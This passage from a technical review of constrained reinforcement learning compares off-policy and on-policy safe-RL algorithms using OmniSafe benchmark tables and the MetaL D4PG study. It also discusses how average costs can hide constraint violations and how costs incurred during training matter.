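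Other results suggest the opposite. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page in the library's documentation, reports that SAC-Lag reached a return of 83.7 at a cost of 12.8 on PointCircle1 after only 3 million training steps. The best PPO variant in Spoor and colleagues' experiments earned 46.1 within the same cost limit. The gap is so large that the two studies may have used different versions of the task.

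In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, Kuznetsov tested six off-policy algorithms on 30 Safety Gymnasium tasks and reports better safety than on-policy competitors at the same performance. Kuznetsov argues that an agent that needs fewer samples also incurs fewer safety penalties. This can be true even if PPO's final policies are better. Spoor and colleagues compared policies at the end of training and did not account for how much data each algorithm needed.

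### Return lost in the OmniSafe benchmark

OmniSafe tested DDPG, TD3 and SAC on ten tasks. Each algorithm had three versions: one that ignored cost, one with an ordinary multiplier and one with a PID-controlled multiplier. The cost limit was 25 throughout. Agents trained for 3 million steps on Humanoid and the four navigation tasks, and for 1 million on the others. The last column of the table shows the highest return among whichever of the six constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit.

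| Task | SAC, ignoring cost: return / cost | SAC-Lag: return / cost | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 5,456 / 943 | 1,897 / 5.7 | 2,078 / 18.2 (DDPG-PID) |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 11,489 / 982 | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,834 / 0.0 (SAC-Lag) |
| Hopper, velocity | 3,538 / 975 | 963 / 20.2 | 1,093 / 15.0 (DDPG-Lag) |
| Humanoid, velocity | 6,040 / 41 | 5,940 / 17.6 | 6,179 / 5.6 (TD3-PID) |
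| Swimmer, velocity | 46.4 / 41 | 11.0 / 22.7 | 28.6 / 22.5 (TD3-PID) |
| Walker2d, velocity | 4,419 / 878 | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,996 / 22.5 (TD3-Lag) |
| CarCircle1 | 43.5 / 407 | 31.4 / 22.3 | 34.4 / 5.0 (SAC-PID) |
| CarGoal1 | 35.7 / 55 | 10.8 / 22.7 | 27.3 / 9.5 (TD3-PID) |
| PointCircle1 | 115.1 / 403 | 83.7 / 12.8 | 83.7 / 12.8 (SAC-Lag) |
| PointGoal1 | 27.0 / 68 | 21.5 / 19.2 | 21.5 / 19.2 (SAC-Lag) |

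On the navigation tasks, the best constrained result was 21% to 27% below the return of SAC without a limit. On the velocity tasks, the difference ranged from a 75% loss on HalfCheetah to a slight gain on Humanoid. Without a limit, SAC had a cost of 41 on Humanoid and above 900 on Ant and HalfCheetah, so it had far less cost to remove on Humanoid. These comparisons use the best of six algorithms, chosen after the fact, so they somewhat understate the loss of return that a designer who has to pick one in advance should expect.

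These figures can include both the return that even a perfect algorithm would have to give up to meet the limit and the return lost to poor training. On HalfCheetah, all six constrained algorithms returned between 2,689 and 2,834. This close agreement suggests that the speed limit itself accounts for nearly all of the loss, since the reward increases with speed.

On CarGoal1, constrained returns ranged from 7.3 to 27.3. SAC-Lag lost 70% of the return that SAC earned without a limit, while TD3-PID lost about 25% compared with TD3 and had less than half of SAC-Lag's cost. Most of SAC-Lag's loss was therefore avoidable, and attributing all of it to the safety limit would greatly overstate the task's difficulty.

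### Three ways of weighting cost in one off-policy algorithm

An older study compares fixed and adjusted weights within a single off-policy algorithm. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, started from D4PG, a relative of TD3 in which many copies of the agent collect data in parallel. All the constrained versions train a combined critic on r − λc and differ in how they set λ:

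- RS-D4PG keeps λ fixed at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100.
- RC-D4PG adjusts λ with the ordinary multiplier rule, as RCPO does.
- MetaL also adjusts λ, but learns the step size of the multiplier rule during training.

To learn the step size, MetaL first updates the multiplier using the stored costs of past episodes. It then splits a batch of stored transitions in two, updates the critic and actor using the first part, and measures the critic's error on the second. Finally, it calculates how the step size affected this error and adjusts the step size to reduce the error.

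The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making three simulated robots walk. Calian and colleagues trained every method for 20,000 episodes with eight seeds, at three cost limits and four settings that change how common violations are. They deliberately included some combinations whose limits no policy could meet, because designers often set limits without knowing what is achievable.

The maximum return was 1,000. The table shows averages over all tasks and settings. "Overshoot" is how far the average violation exceeded the limit, and the last column subtracts 1,000 times the overshoot from the return.

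| Method | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, ignoring cost | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Ordinary multiplier (RC-D4PG) | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Learned step size (MetaL) | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL had the highest penalised return, and it had a higher return and a smaller overshoot than the fixed weight of 0.1. Its lead over the other methods depends on the factor of 1,000 applied to overshoot. If that factor were above about 3,350, the fixed weight of 1 would come first, so a designer who puts more weight on violations may rank the methods differently.

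A fixed weight of 1 had the same overshoot as the ordinary multiplier and a slightly higher return. This is partly because no policy could meet some of the limits. In those cases, the ordinary rule keeps raising λ and the return collapses. MetaL shrinks the step size towards zero, so λ settles at a nearly constant value and the agent learns to do the task with that penalty weight.

However, MetaL's step size responds to the critic's error, not to the trade-off between return and cost. A smaller λ also tends to make the critic's targets easier to predict, so reducing that error may favour return over compliance. The results on Walker, a walking robot, fit this explanation. MetaL returned 976 with an overshoot of 0.13, larger than any of the three limits (0.057 to 0.097). The ordinary multiplier returned 810 and met the limits almost exactly, so they were achievable. For a designer who has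 to respect the limit, the ordinary multiplier was the better method on this robot, despite its lower penalised return.

The results also show that a weight that works well on one task can work poorly on another. A weight of 1 gave the best penalised return of any method on two robots, Walker and Quadruped. On the cart, the same weight reduced the return to 163, while a weight of 0.1 kept it at 855. Even a weight as large as 10 barely improved safety on the humanoid robot, where it gave a return of about 1 and an overshoot of 0.57, close to the 0.62 of the agent that ignored cost.

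### Averages that hide violations

An average cost below the limit can include training runs that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues warn of this and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Readers can often detect such runs from the standard deviation. If the limit is 25, every run's cost lies between 0 and 25, and the average is m, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(25 − m)), or slightly more in small samples. A larger standard deviation means that at least one run exceeded the limit.

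In the OmniSafe benchmark, DDPG-Lag had an average cost of 15.0 on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 21.2. If all costs had been within the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most about 15, even with only three runs, so at least one measurement must have exceeded the limit. For example, three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 45 would produce the published figures. Of the benchmark's 60 constrained results, 41 had an average cost within the limit, and by the same test at least 18 of those 41 include a measurement above it.

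A small standard deviation does not rule out a violation, because the test can only prove that one occurred. If each measurement is an average over several episodes, individual episodes may also have had a much higher safety cost than that average.

### Agents that are safe because they do little

A policy can easily keep its cost low by not attempting the task. In the experiments of Ji, Zhou and colleagues, TRPOSimmerPID, an on-policy method that tracks the remaining cost budget, had a return of 1.4 and a cost of 1.3 on PointGoal1, while TRPO without a cost limit had a return of 27.2 and a cost of 45.9. On CarGoal1, TRPOSimmerPID had a return of 0.24, compared with 36.6 for TRPO. Ranking by cost alone would put the TRPOSimmerPID policies near the top.

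The weight of 1 probably had a similar effect in the cart task. Overshoot was zero, but raising the weight to 100 changed the return by less than 2 points, which suggests that the agent had already stopped trying to swing up the pole.

An agent can also appear safe because it has not yet learned the task well. After a million steps on Humanoid, OmniSafe's off-policy agents had not violated the speed limit, apparently because they had not fully learned to run. OmniSafe therefore reports the results after 3 million steps.

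The way a method ends an episode can also determine its measured cost. Ji, Zhou and colleagues note that some of their early-termination agents have a cost of exactly 25.00 because the episode stops when the agent uses up its allowance. This figure does not show what the robot would do if the episode continued.

### Costs incurred before the test

Most of these results describe only the end of training. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of steps, and OmniSafe's table does not give total costs over training. For an agent that learns in the real world, the costs incurred earlier in training may account for most of the harm.

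An off-policy agent could average eight times the cost limit throughout training and still do less total harm than a PPO agent that stays at the limit, because it trains for far fewer steps. As a rough calculation, a PPO run of 35 million steps contains 35,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If every episode had a cost of exactly 25, the limit, the total would be 875,000. An off-policy run of 3 million steps contains 3,000 such episodes, so an average cost of 200 per episode would bring its total to 600,000.

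Training in fewer steps may not lower the total safety cost if the agent explores with a riskier policy. Including the safety cost incurred during training can also change how off-policy methods rank, as it did for COX-Q and CAL in Li and colleagues' driving tests.
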